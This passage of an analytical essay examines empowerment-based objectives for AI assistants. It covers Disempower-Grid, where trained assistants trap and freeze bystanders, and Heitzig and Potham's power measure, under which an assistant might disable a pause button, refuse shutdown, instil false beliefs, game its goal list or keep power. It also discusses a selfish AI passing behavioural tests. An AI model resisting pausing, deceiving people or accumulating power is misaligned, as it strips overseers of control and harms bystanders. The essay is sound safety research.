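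Steven Byrnes doubted that an AI would estimate empowerment well just because it was generally intelligent. He pointed out that he has human-level intelligence and no idea how to spend a trillion dollars to empower a pet turtle as much as possible. He argued that an AI would learn the everyday concept of empowerment from examples of people helping people, and that those examples wouldn't show it how to extend the concept to a strange future. He would rather have researchers write down the formula now and train the AI on many worked examples. Cannell replied that he wasn't relying on a learned concept, because empowerment would be the AI's built-in objective.

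That reply shifts the difficulty to whoever builds the objective. A capable system also doesn't need a separate estimate of its own empowerment. The agents that Song and colleagues studied browsed websites and found a hidden password without calculating their empowerment, which the researchers estimated afterwards from records. So an AI could become very capable without anyone solving the estimation problem.

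Even if a person's power is no harder for an AI to estimate than its own, the AI is less likely to notice errors about the person's. A selfish AI can discover errors about its own power when its plans fail, but an assistant that overestimates a person's power can carry out its plans perfectly and leave the person worse off. Cannell's argument is stronger for mistakes about the physical world, which would hamper both kinds of AI, than for mistakes about what a particular person can understand or work out.

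### Stopping where the person has a choice

One way to limit these errors is to use a rough estimate without letting the assistant search for high scores. Ellis, Myers and colleagues did this in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) with assistants that suggest code. A suggestion often begins well and then includes a decision the programmer would have made differently. The researchers wanted the assistant to write the routine parts and stop where the programmer had a real choice.

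The method cuts a finished program at a random point and uses a language model to estimate how predictable the following text is. It keeps the longest stretch whose combined probability stays above a threshold, and the assistant learns to write that stretch and stop. If the next four pieces of text have probabilities of 0.99, 0.97, 0.95 and 0.5, the running products are about 0.99, 0.96, 0.91 and 0.46. With a threshold of 0.8, the assistant learns to write the first three pieces and leave the fourth to the programmer.

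Predictability is linked to empowerment because a person's next word can't carry more information about the future than its own unpredictability. Predictable text therefore gives the programmer little influence, and they lose little when the assistant writes it. But unpredictable text doesn't necessarily give them much influence. A programmer's choice between two variable names may be as unpredictable as their choice between two algorithms, and the method would then leave both to them.

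In simulations on 554 programming problems, a language model played the programmer and could accept or reject the assistants' suggestions. Its success rate was on average 192 per cent higher with the new assistants than with ones trained on ordinary stretches of code. Ellis and colleagues also found that acceptance was an unreliable guide to usefulness, because some assistants that made very short suggestions had them accepted about as often but produced fewer correct programs.

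In a double-blind study, 18 people then tried two assistants for 15 minutes each: the new one and an untrained model limited to 20 tokens (short pieces of text) per suggestion. Asked which they would rather use, 78 per cent chose the new one. It made fewer suggestions (about 208 per person against 333), and people accepted a larger share of them (8.1 per cent against 6.2 per cent). They also deleted less of what they had accepted. The difference in how relevant people found the suggestions, 61 per cent to 39, was not statistically significant. This is good evidence that leaving decisions to people makes an assistant more pleasant to use, although some of the preference may be for fewer and shorter suggestions.

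The study can't show how well the estimate would hold up under strong optimisation. The method chose the training text once, before training began, and the assistant learned to imitate that text. Training never rewarded it for finding higher-scoring text, so it had no incentive to exploit the language model's mistakes.

A direct test would hold an estimator fixed while assistants searched harder and harder for high scores. At each level of effort, researchers would record the estimate, the person's true empowerment and how often the person got what they wanted. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* used a similar design for learned scores of text. Myers and colleagues tracked the person's reward as ESR trained, but the estimator was also changing. Daubt and Redder changed the objective between runs. The small text games in which Song and colleagues could compute the true value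 would be practical for such a test.

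## Who loses power when an assistant empowers one person?

Cannell's immunity argument concerns one person and the AI that serves them, but homes, offices and hospitals contain other people. An assistant that maximises its user's empowerment gives no weight to bystanders (people its actions affect but whom nobody trained it to help), even if it estimates the user's empowerment perfectly.

Bystanders may also reduce the user's empowerment. Shah and colleagues treat other agents' actions as noise in the link between an agent's actions and its future. Suppose the user and a bystander each have a switch for the same hall light, and flipping either one changes whether the light is on. If the bystander flips theirs half the time, at random, the light is as likely to be on as off whatever the user does, so the user's empowerment over it is 0 bits. An assistant could raise this to 1 bit by taping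 the bystander's switch in place.

### The box in the hallway

In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (first version, November 2025, titled *When Empowerment Disempowers*), Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) looked for such effects in Disempower-Grid, a set of small grid worlds. Each world contains a simulated user, a simulated bystander and an assistant. The user and the bystander each plan a route to their own goal and earn 1 unit of reward for reaching it. A new goal then appears elsewhere, so a person who can move freely keeps earning reward. Neither person's reward depends on the other's.

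Walls and boxes block the way, and the assistant can move boxes. It doesn't know what either person's goal is. Over 250 rounds of training, it learns by trial and error to maximise the user's effective empowerment. Yang and colleagues gave it different abilities:

- An assistant with a body can push and pull the boxes next to it.
- A more limited one can push boxes but not pull them, so some of its mistakes are permanent.
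- An assistant without a body can move any box on the grid, but can't stand in anyone's way.
- A more powerful version of this one can also freeze the bystander for four steps.

Each set of abilities had its own example layout, and the trained assistant reduced the bystander's empowerment in all four. This happened with each of the four objectives tested, none of which used the user's goal.

In the layout where the assistant can push and pull boxes, it pushes a box to the right, which increases the user's empowerment but traps the bystander in a hallway. Yang and colleagues point out that the user would have gained just as much if the assistant had stepped aside without touching the box. The assistant could also pull the box back, but it never does. They attribute this to the assistant not knowing either person's goal. But knowing the bystander's goal wouldn't have been enough, because the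 assistant's score gave it no reason to act on that knowledge.

The assistant that could freeze the bystander learned to do so when trained only to increase the user's empowerment. It froze the bystander more often as training went on, and more freezing was associated with higher empowerment for the user and lower for the bystander. Freezing presumably works like taping down the switch, since a frozen bystander can't move into the user's path.

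### How much the bystander lost, and how often

Yang and colleagues measure the bystander's loss by comparing the trained assistant with a reference assistant in the same world:

$$D_B = J_B(\text{reference}) - J_B(\text{trained})$$

J_B is the bystander's effective empowerment, summed over time with later steps discounted. D_B is J_B with a reference assistant minus J_B with the trained one, so a positive D_B means the trained assistant has disempowered the bystander. The result depends on the reference, which can be an assistant that acts at random. Suppose J_B is 12 with an assistant that does nothing, 10 with a random one that keeps pushing boxes around, and 11 with the trained one. The trained assistant disempowers the bystander compared with the assistant that does nothing, but empowers them compared with the random one.

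The program estimates a person's empowerment by trying each of their possible first moves, letting everyone act at random after that, and recording where the person ends up. The score counts only the person's position, so control over irrelevant lamps can't raise it. But because the assistant also acts at random in these simulations, the estimate reflects the boxes it has already moved but not how it would interfere next. Du and colleagues' estimate also misses this future interference.

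Bystanders lost empowerment in 27 to 96 per cent of randomly generated worlds, depending on the assistant's abilities and objective. The generator used boxes to trap the user at the start and kept the other boxes off the bystander's route, so the user needed help and the bystander had freedom to lose. The effect therefore isn't confined to a few hand-built layouts, but these percentages aren't estimates of how often it would occur in real homes.

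The rate still varied widely between objectives on the same layouts. In the example layouts, the assistant that could only push boxes helped the user less than the one that could also pull them, but disempowered the bystander to a similar degree. Taking abilities away from an assistant can therefore reduce the help it gives without reducing the harm.

Yang and colleagues also made 110 versions of the hallway layout by moving the goals and the keys that people needed to reach them. The assistant disempowered the bystander in 106. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway and blocked the assistant from pushing the box across. All 110 versions have the same walls and boxes, so they are closer to one repeated test than to 110 separate tests. But they do show that the bystander can lose power even when the two people have different goals.

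A theorem in the study gives a sufficient condition for the bystander to lose empowerment overall. It concerns trade-off actions, which, compared with the reference, raise the user's long-run empowerment and lower the bystander's. The condition is that ηδ is greater than ε, where η is how much more often the trained assistant takes such actions, δ is the least empowerment the bystander loses from each one, and ε is the most the bystander gains from everything else.

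This condition can count the same loss several times, because δ already covers the whole future. Suppose a box costs the bystander 1 bit at each of ten steps, and the reference assistant would remove it at once. The true loss is 10 bits, but the remaining loss is at least 5 bits at six of those steps, so ηδ is 30. If the assistant had also done the bystander a favour worth 20 bits at the start, the bystander would be 10 bits better off but would still count as disempowered under the theorem. The experiments don't depend on the theorem, but it needs a stricter condition.

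### Did the harm grow with training?

In Disempower-Grid, the harm to the bystander grew as the assistant learned. In the 106 layouts, the user's empowerment was higher in the last five rounds of training than in the first five, and the bystander's was lower. An assistant might harm bystanders from the start because its objective leaves them out, but the objective here stayed the same throughout training, so the increase in harm was an effect of stronger optimisation.

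Whether a bystander's loss is a Goodhart effect depends on whose wishes make up the true objective. Yang and colleagues found that bystanders could lose reward as well as influence. If the true objective is what the user wants, and the user cares only about their own reward, this loss doesn't count against the proxy. But suppose training gives the user 3 more units of reward, the bystander loses 2, and the user values each of the bystander's units as much as w of their own. The true objective then changes by 3 − 2w, so it falls if w is greater than 1.5. It rises by 2 if the user cares about the bystander half as much as about themselves (w = 0.5), but it may fall if the bystander is the user's child.

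Cannell restricts his claim to egocentric goals, so Disempower-Grid doesn't refute it. But few users are indifferent to everyone they live and work with. When a hospital buys an assistant for its nurses, for example, the true objective includes patients' losses from the start.

### Adding the bystander to the objective

An obvious fix is joint empowerment, in which the assistant maximises the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Tessa van der Heiden and colleagues proposed it in 2020 and found that it helped agents coordinate on shared tasks. Yang and colleagues tried it on the 106 layouts where the original objective had disempowered the bystander. In about half of them, the bystander's empowerment rose to about 2 per cent above its level with a random assistant, and in the rest it didn't change significantly. (Their paper puts the share of layouts with a rise at 52 per cent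 in one place and at 48 per cent, or 51 layouts, in another.)

Joint empowerment therefore removed most of the harm, but the user's reward was significantly lower than under the original objective, while the bystander's was significantly higher. However, *When Empowerment Disempowers in Multi-Agent Assistance*, a conference abstract by Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), describes extensions that empower one person without harming another. The longer study's results don't rule this out. In the example layout, the assistant could have spared the bystander without hurting the user by stepping aside, yet the joint assistant left the user worse off than the original one did. It may just have learned a harder objective less well. The user and the bystander both did better with it than with a random assistant.

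Designers could also give the bystander a smaller weight λ and maximise J_U + λJ_B, where J_U is the user's total. When the harm brings the user nothing, as with the box, any λ above zero prevents it. But if freezing the bystander gives the user 0.3 bits and takes 1 bit from the bystander, the assistant will keep doing it if λ is below 0.3. The definition of empowerment doesn't determine λ, so somebody has to decide how much the bystander's freedom counts relative to the user's. The assistant would also need to know what every bystander can do, which Yang and colleagues consider unrealistic when there are many of them.

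Even an equal weight doesn't always protect the bystander. If both people flip their hall switches at random, each is noise to the other:

| | User | Bystander | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both switches work | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Bystander's switch taped down | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| User's switch taped down | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |

An assistant that maximises the sum will tape down one of the switches, and the score doesn't tell it which.

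Another option is to give everyone an assistant of their own. Shah and colleagues simulated two agents joined by a tendon, each maximising its own empowerment. A stronger agent came to dominate a weaker one, but agents of similar strength cooperated. The simulation is very different from human society, but it gives some reason to worry about people whose assistants are weaker than their neighbours'. Cannell expects AI systems that empower humanity broadly to coordinate more easily than systems that each serve particular people, because their objectives would be more alike.

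### An AI that empowers itself first

An AI that gathers power for itself can disempower everyone else, including the people it is supposed to help. Cannell expects even an altruistic AI to begin by gathering power for itself. He suggests in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* that it would at first get the best return from improving itself, and he adds in a comment that it would probably need a drive towards its own empowerment to start learning.

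Salge and Polani likewise expected a helpful robot to look after itself. A household robot might do this by avoiding falls down the stairs, but a system more capable than people could do it by controlling computers, money and institutions.

In Cannell's description, altruistic and selfish designs are nearly identical. Both predict possible futures, but the altruistic design estimates how much power other people have in them, while the selfish one estimates its own. Cannell takes this to suggest that alignment may be easier than many people expect. But a difference that small is also easy to get wrong. An AI that kept its early drive to empower itself for too long, or that estimated the wrong agent's power, would at first behave just like one that worked.

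Behavioural tests can't reveal such a mistake while the two designs behave alike. Suppose the designers think there is a 50 per cent chance that their AI is altruistic, and that an altruistic AI and a selfish one would each pass a certain test 95 per cent of the time. The probability that the AI is altruistic then stays at 50 per cent however many times it passes. If a selfish AI would pass only 90 per cent of the time, ten passes in a row would raise that probability to about 63 per cent.

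Cannell suggests that uploading, which means moving human minds into computers, could distinguish an altruistic AI from a selfish one. He expects the altruistic AI to support it and the selfish one to oppose it, whatever it says. Uploading doesn't exist, and an AI that could offer it would probably already be very powerful, so he wants to run the test early in a simulated world. The result is useful only if the AI behaves there as it would outside.

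The objective therefore has to be right before the AI gains its power. Several protections against Goodhart effects allow for an objective that is wrong at first. Designers can stop optimising early, replace a proxy that has started to do harm, or correct an overestimate once its results are visible, but only while the AI can't prevent it.

Even an AI with the right objective has to decide when to hand over its power. Cannell thinks that once people have uploaded, the AI may conclude that they can use its computers better than it can, and that it has no further reason to exist. Suppose the AI's resources double every period it keeps them, and it hands them over in period t. People have no empowerment before then and t + 3 bits from then on. The best time for the handover is the same as in the savings example, period 6 with a discount factor of 0.9 and period 96 with 0.99. People would wait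 longest under the extreme patience that Cannell's convergence argument requires.

If the AI gave people power over itself, as Cannell expects, its resources would already add to their empowerment, so they wouldn't need a handover. But the AI would also need the corrigibility that Cannell hopes to do without, because it would have to obey requests that lower its score, such as a request to shut down.

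### Humanity as a single agent

If the objective covered everyone, nobody would be a bystander. Cannell prefers this approach, but he recognises that combining different people's empowerment may require something like a theory of government. He isn't sure whether the AI could avoid this problem by calculating empowerment for "a single coordinated mega-agent" made up of everybody.

*Perception-action loops of multiple agents* models two agents in one environment as two senders sharing a communication line, and identifies limits on what they can achieve with and without coordination. In the hall light example, if the user and the bystander count as one agent, their empowerment is 1 bit in every row of the table, because between them they can always set the lamp. An AI that maximised this score would be indifferent to whether one or both switches worked, and to whose switch it taped down. When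 both switches work, the score also counts control that neither person has unless they cooperate.

If ten independent switches control ten lamps, the group has 10 bits of empowerment whether two people hold five switches each or one person holds all ten. The sum of their individual scores is also 10 bits in both cases. But if the AI divides options instead of switches, the sum is higher when they are shared equally. Splitting 100 options equally between two people gives a total of about 11.3 bits, while splitting them 99 to 1 gives about 6.6. The group score doesn't depend on how either is divided. A measure could penalise inequality directly, but its designers would have to choose the penalty.

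One person's loss of power can also make little difference to a large total. Cannell remarks that an AI empowering all of humanity might accept some suicides, since they would hardly lower the total. He offers this as a way for the AI to respect people who want to die. Imprisoning someone who wanted to be free would lower the total just as little, and might raise it if the prisoner had been getting in other people's way.

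Cannell leaves open who belongs to the group. He answers "maybe yes" to whether the AI would also empower animals, aliens, the dead or the Earth, depending on how broadly it recognises agents. He suggests defining agents as systems that maintain power over the future. By that definition, a large company is more clearly an agent than a prisoner is, and the people who most need empowerment are the easiest to overlook. A powerful AI would also qualify, and if it counted itself among the agents it was meant to empower, it could raise the group's score by keeping its power instead of handing any over.

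## Can a different measure of human power close the gaps?

An assistant that maximises empowerment can give a person influence that they don't want, that they can't use, or that does too much harm to somebody else. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) proposes a measure of power meant to avoid these failures. An earlier version, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), contains the only simulation in the two papers.

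Heitzig and Potham's assistant, like Cannell's, doesn't try to find out what a particular person wants, but it needs a list of goals people might have and a model of how someone with each goal would behave. Five equations determine the assistant's actions from these inputs. Heitzig and Potham narrow down the equations with axioms, conditions they think a sensible measure should meet.

### Counting the goals a person can reach

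A goal g is a set of states of the world, any of which would satisfy the person. The first equation defines the person's capability, which is roughly the chance that they would attain g if they pursued it:

$$C_g(s)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } s \text{ is in } g\\ \beta_h\,\mathbb{E}[C_g(s')] & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here s′ is the next state and β_h is the person's discount factor (the papers use γ for discount factors). C is zero if events end outside g. If β_h is 0.9 and the person is certain to reach a goal in three steps, C is 0.9³, or about 0.73.

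The axioms require C to depend only on how likely different courses of events are. C must be 0 only when the person has no chance of reaching the goal and 1 only when they have reached it, and it must rise whenever the prospects one step ahead improve. Several formulas meet these conditions, and Heitzig and Potham pick the simplest.

The second equation combines all the goals on the list into individual power, in bits:

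$$I_h(s)=\log_2\sum_{g}C_g(s)^{\zeta}$$

These two equations deal with the irrelevant lamps and the miswired buttons. Suppose the list of goals contains the four things a person might want, plus having none of them, which is the starting state. With four working buttons and almost no discounting, all five goals are within reach and individual power is log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits. With the ten lamps, or with miswired buttons whose labels the person trusts, only the starting goal is within reach and individual power is 0, whereas empowerment was 10 bits with the lamps and 2 bits with the miswired buttons.

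The axioms behind the second equation require that all goals be treated alike and that goals the person can't reach add nothing to their power. Delaying every goal equally must not change which of two states ranks higher, and a person's power across two unconnected situations must equal the sum of their power in each. The last axiom, a preference for reliability, requires ζ to be greater than 1. With ζ = 2, the value Heitzig and Potham favour, someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has 1 bit of power. Someone who can choose between two coin tosses, each with its own two possible outcomes, can reach any of four goals with probability ½, so their power is log₂(4 × ¼) = 0 bits.

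With ζ above 1, the assistant also avoids offering people more options than they can handle. Suppose every item on a menu fulfils a different goal, and the person chooses noisily in the way that Myers and colleagues' theorem assumes, with κ = 3:

| Items on the menu | Empowerment | Individual power | Chance of picking a wanted item that is on the menu |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.00 bits | 1.60 bits | 87% |
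| 19 | 4.25 bits | 2.40 bits | 53% |
| 100 | 6.64 bits | 1.51 bits | 17% |

Heitzig and Potham show that the best number of items to offer is about (e^κ − 1)/(ζ − 1), which is 19 here. An assistant that maximised empowerment would offer all 100.

However, the shorter menu isn't clearly better for the person. If they are equally likely to want any of the 100 items, they get what they want 17 per cent of the time from the full menu but only 10 per cent of the time from the shorter one, because the item they want usually isn't on it. Maximising individual power therefore lowers their average chance of success. This wouldn't happen with ζ = 1, since individual power would then rank menus by average success, but the reliability axiom rules that value out. The axiom assumes that a few dependable options are worth more to people than many undependable ones, rather than leaving that judgement to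 them.

### How individual power compares with empowerment

Heitzig and Potham prove (Proposition 3) that, in a single choice, individual power is at least as large as empowerment if ζ is 1, the person chooses perfectly and every outcome is one of their possible goals. This seems to conflict with the chain of bounds from Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, in which empowerment is at least as large as a lower bound calculated from individual power.

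Both results hold for the two buttons that light the wrong lamp a quarter of the time. A person who wants either lamp gets it with probability 0.75, so their individual power is log₂(0.75 + 0.75), or about 0.58 bits. Their empowerment is about 0.19 bits. The floor on empowerment is lower than individual power but rises with it. Here it is 1 − h(0.25), where h is the uncertainty about whether an attempt succeeds, which is also about 0.19 bits. So individual power is above empowerment, and the floor is no higher than empowerment.

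The gap arises because the two measures score unreliable success differently. A success rate of 0.75 for each lamp is 1.5 times the chance rate, and individual power is the logarithm of that ratio. Empowerment measures how much information the lamp gives about the button.

With the recommended ζ of 2, individual power in this example is log₂(2 × 0.75²), or about 0.17 bits, slightly less than empowerment. For ζ above 1, Heitzig and Potham prove only that individual power is at least as large as a version of empowerment that subtracts a penalty for unpredictable outcomes.

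Proposition 3 doesn't show that empowerment is a safe substitute for individual power either. It assumes that every outcome is a goal, which rules out irrelevant lamps, and that the person always knows the best action, which rules out confusing controls.

### Dividing power between people

The third equation combines the individual power of everyone affected:

$$P(s)=-\log_2\sum_{h}2^{-\xi I_h(s)}$$

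Everyone counts equally, and adding an all-powerful person to the population does not change P. The form also follows from either of two further axioms. One requires P to rise when power moves from a stronger person to a weaker one without reversing their order. The other requires that some losses to one person be so large that no gain to an equally powerful person can outweigh them. The parameter ξ sets how strongly the measure favours the weaker person.

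This equation is meant to prevent harm to bystanders of the kind that Yang and colleagues observed. Suppose an assistant can freeze a bystander to help its user. In the first case below, the user is already the more powerful of the two. In the second, the bystander is:

| | User | Bystander | Sum | P with ξ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: leave the bystander alone | 3 bits | 1 bit | 4 | 0.68 |
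| Case 1: freeze the bystander | 5 bits | 0 bits | 5 | −0.04 |
| Case 2: leave the bystander alone | 1 bit | 6 bits | 7 | 0.96 |
| Case 2: freeze the bystander | 1.3 bits | 5 bits | 6.3 | 1.19 |

An assistant that maximised the sum would freeze the bystander only in the first case, and one that maximised P would do so only in the second. Inequality aversion protects the weak bystander, but it also leads the assistant to take 1 bit from a strong bystander to give the user 0.3 bits. It also wouldn't stop an assistant from taping down one of the two switches for the hall light, because this raises one person's power and lowers nobody's.

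Heitzig and Potham especially want to protect a person's last bit of choice. They prove that if everyone has 1 bit, no gain to k other people can make up for reducing one person to 0, as long as k is at most 2^ξ − 1. With ξ = 1, the value they chose in 2025, this guarantee holds only when k is 1. If one person loses all choice while two others rise from 1 bit to slightly more than 2 each, P goes up. Extending the guarantee to gains by a million others would require a ξ of about 20, and extending it to eight billion would require about 33. At such values, the assistant would attend almost only to the people with the least power.

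A preference for equality doesn't guarantee an equal split either. Heitzig and Potham give an example in which a person's power in bits is the square of their share of a resource. An equal split gives two people 0.25 bits each and a P of −0.75, while giving everything to one of them yields a P of −0.58, so the assistant does that. When power grows in proportion to resources, or more slowly, the assistant splits them equally.

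### Power now and power later

The fourth equation turns P at each moment into a single long-term score:

$$L(s_t)=-\log_2\mathbb{E}\Big(\sum_{u\ge t}\beta_a^{\,u-t}\,2^{-\eta P(s_u)}\Big)^{\rho}$$

Here β_a is the assistant's discount factor. The axioms for time include a mild preference for earlier power and a rule that adding the same beginning to two possible futures can't change which one ranks higher. These axioms leave three possible formulas. Heitzig and Potham choose the one with η above zero because it favours steady power over a mixture of very high and very low power. They similarly choose ρ above zero so that the assistant prefers a guaranteed amount of power to a gamble.

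This choice largely fixes the delayed handover, in which an AI that added up people's bits kept its growing resources until period 96 with a discount factor of 0.99. If we set ξ, η and ρ to 1 and treat the people as one person, an AI that maximised L would hand over in period 3. With a discount factor of 0.9, it would hand over at once, because periods without power lower L so much.

The same feature makes the assistant more likely to block choices that close off others. In the earlier example, a person can live in any of four towns or enter a monastery for good. With ξ, η and ρ at 1, the penalty for each day is 1/5 if all five goals are open, 1/4 if the assistant bars the monastery, and 1 once the person is inside. With a discount factor of 0.9, the assistant leaves the monastery open only if the person's chance of entering on a given day is below about 0.7 per cent. In the 2025 version,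 the assistant averages its predictions over all the goals a person might have, so with five goals it would expect a much higher chance than that and bar the monastery.

Heitzig and Potham consider a similar case in which an assistant can give someone a pill that causes a permanent coma. If the person can reach effectively 100 goals while awake and the discount factor is 0.99, the assistant gives them the pill only if the chance that they take it is less than about one in a million at each step. Most people would approve of this caution, but the calculation depends only on how many goals are within reach afterwards, so it doesn't account for the difference between a coma and a vocation that the person has thought about for years.

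Heitzig and Potham argue that the assistant might ask for confirmation before carrying out an irreversible order but would eventually obey, because otherwise the person couldn't attain the goal. Their formal example assumes an assistant that cares only about present power and has committed in advance to obeying confirmed orders. The person gives the wrong order 10 per cent of the time and has a discount factor of 0.99. Asking once for confirmation raises the person's capability from 0.89 to 0.96, and asking twice lowers it slightly because of the delay. (The 2025 version treated the delay differently and had the assistant ask twice.) An assistant that cared about future power and had made no such commitment would have a reason to refuse the order, as in the monastery case.

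### Does softer maximisation help?

The fifth equation gives the probability that the assistant takes an action a:

$$\Pr(a\mid s)\propto 2^{\kappa_a Q(s,a)}$$

Q is the long-term power, in bits, that the assistant expects after the action, and κ_a is how strongly it prefers high scores. If κ_a is 1, an action that scores 1 bit higher is twice as likely to be chosen. A strict maximiser has an infinite κ_a and always takes the highest-scoring action.

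Heitzig and Potham have two main reasons for keeping κ_a finite. First, the assistant's model of the world may contain errors, which would make some actions seem empowering when they aren't. Second, the measure will almost certainly miss some aspects of power, and full maximisation could drive the missed aspects to very bad values, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem. In 2025, Heitzig and Potham also wanted the assistant to explore so that it could improve its model.

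We can test this with a hypothetical choice among 1,001 plans. A thousand are scored correctly and would each give people 5 bits. The other exploits an error, so it scores 10 bits but gives people nothing. The assistant picks this bad plan about 3 per cent of the time if κ_a is 1, 51 per cent if it is 2, and more than 99.99 per cent if it is 5.

Soft maximisation therefore reduces Goodhart effects in a single decision, since a strict maximiser would pick the bad plan every time, however many good ones there were. But κ_a is a form of optimisation strength, and people do worse as it increases, so the objective is not immune to Goodhart's law. A low κ_a also does not protect against large errors. If the bad plan scored 20 bits, an assistant with a κ_a of 1 would pick it 97 per cent of the time.

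Soft maximisation may only slow the harm over many decisions. If the assistant faces the first choice 100 times with κ_a at 1, it has about a 96 per cent chance of picking the bad plan at least once. Soft maximisation helps more when people can notice the damage and undo it before the next decision.

A soft maximiser also sometimes takes actions that it scores as bad. Heitzig and Potham note that their assistant would have some probability above zero of flipping a switch that destroys the world. If one of two available actions scores 10 bits lower than the other, an assistant with κ_a at 1 takes the worse one about once in 1,000 decisions, so the chance of at least one such mistake in 1,000 decisions is about 62 per cent. A κ_a of 5 makes these mistakes negligible but makes the assistant almost certain to exploit the error in the previous example. Heitzig and Potham suggest that the assistant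 could plan as if it will make many mistakes later, which would keep it away from dangerous switches, while choosing its actual moves more strictly. This would reduce accidents, but it wouldn't help with errors in the measure.

They also mention using long-term power as a limit instead of a target. An assistant could do any task someone gave it, provided it didn't expect people's power to fall. It would have no reason to search for ever higher scores, although it might still allow a harmful plan if it misjudged the plan's effect on power.

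### What the evidence covers

The 2025 simulation had one assistant and one simulated person in a small grid world. The person was behind a locked door they couldn't open and wanted to reach a particular square. The assistant didn't know which square, and its list of possible goals contained every open one. It learned by trial and error, with ζ = 2, ξ = 1, η = 1.1, κ_a = 5 and both discount factors set to 0.99. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way.

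This shows that the objective can produce useful help without information about a person's goal, but it is a weak test of the repairs. There was only one person, so there was no inequality to avoid. Every square was a goal, so nothing like the irrelevant lamps could attract the assistant. During training, the person followed the same learned behaviour that the assistant used to predict them, so its model of the person was accurate. Heitzig and Potham didn't run an empowerment maximiser in the same grid or vary how hard the assistant optimised.

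The other predictions come from proofs, calculations for very small examples, and informal arguments:

| Predicted behaviour | Support |
|---|---|
| Fetches the key, opens the door and steps aside | Simulation, five runs |
| Limits the number of options | Proof for one person making one choice |
| Asks for confirmation | Calculation for an assistant that cares only about present power |
| Makes binding commitments | Proof for one perfectly rational person and a strictly maximising assistant |
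| Allows a pause button but disables a destroy button | Approximations and a numerical calculation |
| Withholds the means of self-harm | Calculation in the 2025 version |
| Gives people false beliefs about one another | Calculation in the 2025 version |
| Ends up with more power than the person | Constructed example in the 2025 version |
| Follows social norms | Argument |

The result about commitments is encouraging because it addresses the problem of controls that people can't understand. Suppose a person wants one of two tasks done, and ζ is 2. If the assistant truthfully labels a button for each task, a perfectly rational person has 1 bit of power. If the assistant does one of the tasks itself, the person has 0 bits. If it leaves the buttons unlabelled and the person has to guess, they have −1 bit. An assistant with this objective would therefore explain its controls, whereas an assistant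 that maximizes empowerment has no reason to.

The result about pause buttons is more worrying, because the more useful an AI believes itself to be, the less willing it is to let people pause it. Suppose a person can reach effectively 100 goals with the AI's help and 90 while it is paused. By Heitzig and Potham's calculation, an AI with a discount factor of 0.99 leaves the button working only if it expects the person to press it less than about one time in eleven. If the person could reach only 50 goals while the AI is paused, the same formula gives a limit of about one time in 100.

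Heitzig and Potham say that corrigibility emerges from their objective, but acknowledge that the assistant might sometimes refuse to let people pause or destroy it. They aren't sure this is undesirable, since it happens only when the refusal increases human power as they measure it. But people need a pause button most when the AI's estimate of human power is wrong. An AI that overestimates how much it helps would disable the button for the same reason as one that does help.

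In the example of false beliefs, two people can each cooperate or defect. If they know what to expect of each other, one defects and is certain to attain their goal, while the other cooperates and succeeds a third of the time. If the assistant makes each think the other will defect, both cooperate and both succeed 75 per cent of the time. The deception raises the assistant's score and the average success rate, so it is a failure only if the people also care about the truth. Heitzig and Potham suggest adding a penalty for false beliefs.

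In the example about the assistant's own power, the assistant opens a series of boxes containing switches, most of which only it can read. It gives the person the switches the person can read and keeps the rest, because handing those over would waste time. The person becomes more powerful, but the assistant ends up controlling more of the world than the person does.

### Mistakes about how people behave

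Individual power avoids the faults of empowerment only if the assistant has a good model of the person. Suppose the person types strings into the encrypting box. A realistic model predicts that they can't find the string for the future they want, so the box gives them almost no power. But if the model assumes people always choose the best action, it predicts that the person can select any of 2¹²⁸ futures, and the box scores 128 bits, the same as its empowerment score.

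Smaller errors matter too. In the menu example, an assistant that estimated a person's κ at 5 instead of 3 would offer 147 items instead of 19. If the person's κ was really 3, they would find the item they wanted 12 per cent of the time. Their individual power would be about 1.1 bits instead of 2.4, even though the assistant would estimate that the longer menu gave them more power.

Heitzig and Potham acknowledge this danger, warning that training could produce convenient but inaccurate models and goal lists, and hence "wishful thinking", particularly about human behaviour. If the assistant estimates people's rationality separately in each situation, it has a good reason to create conditions in which people think clearly, but just as strong a reason to create ones in which its model overestimates their rationality. Heitzig and Potham call for independent researchers to look for weaknesses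 in the whole approach, and they plan a further paper on estimating these measures in large environments and testing them.

### Gaming the list of goals

The second equation gives every goal on the list equal weight, so the result depends on how finely the list divides them. Suppose the list contains two goals, seeing one's family and having breakfast, and the assistant can keep only one within reach. Keeping either one scores 0 bits. If the list instead divides breakfast into 16 kinds of cereal, keeping breakfast scores 4 bits and keeping family still scores 0, so the assistant would protect the choice of cereal over seeing family. The irrelevant lamps raised the same problem, which resembles Thorstad's objection that the power-seeking theorems depend on how a modeller divides up the world.

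Heitzig and Potham recognise that an uneven list of goals can distort the measure and that someone could manipulate it. They hope to derive the list from what language models have learned about human goals, without collecting data about individuals. But an assistant that could influence this process might raise its score without changing anything else in the world. If a person could attain just one goal, replacing it with a thousand equally attainable variants would add about 10 bits to the score.

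Ruiz-Serra and colleagues identify the same danger. They announce a companion paper on how an assistant that maximises attainment can game the choice of its own goals, with a proposed fix, but it doesn't seem to have appeared yet.

Heitzig and Potham suggest treating every possible state of the world as a goal, so that no separate list is needed. This makes the list of goals harder to manipulate, but it brings back the lamp problem. Ten switches can produce 1,024 patterns of light, and each pattern would now count as a goal, so the lamps would score 10 bits and the four useful buttons only 2. A designer therefore has to choose between a list that reflects what people care about, which someone has to get right, and a neutral list that gives weight to things nobody wants.

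They also describe a compromise in which the assistant gradually learns which goals are likely and weights them accordingly. This would stop cereal from outweighing family, as long as the assistant learned that the person cared more about family. But the assistant would then depend partly on inferring what a person wants, which Cannell hoped to avoid for long-term goals.

### Could a monitor become a target?

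Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose another use for attainment, which is to monitor a system that people already use. Their satisfaction floor is a lower limit on goal revelation, the information that events give an observer about what a person was pursuing. It requires two averages from records of sessions between people and the system:

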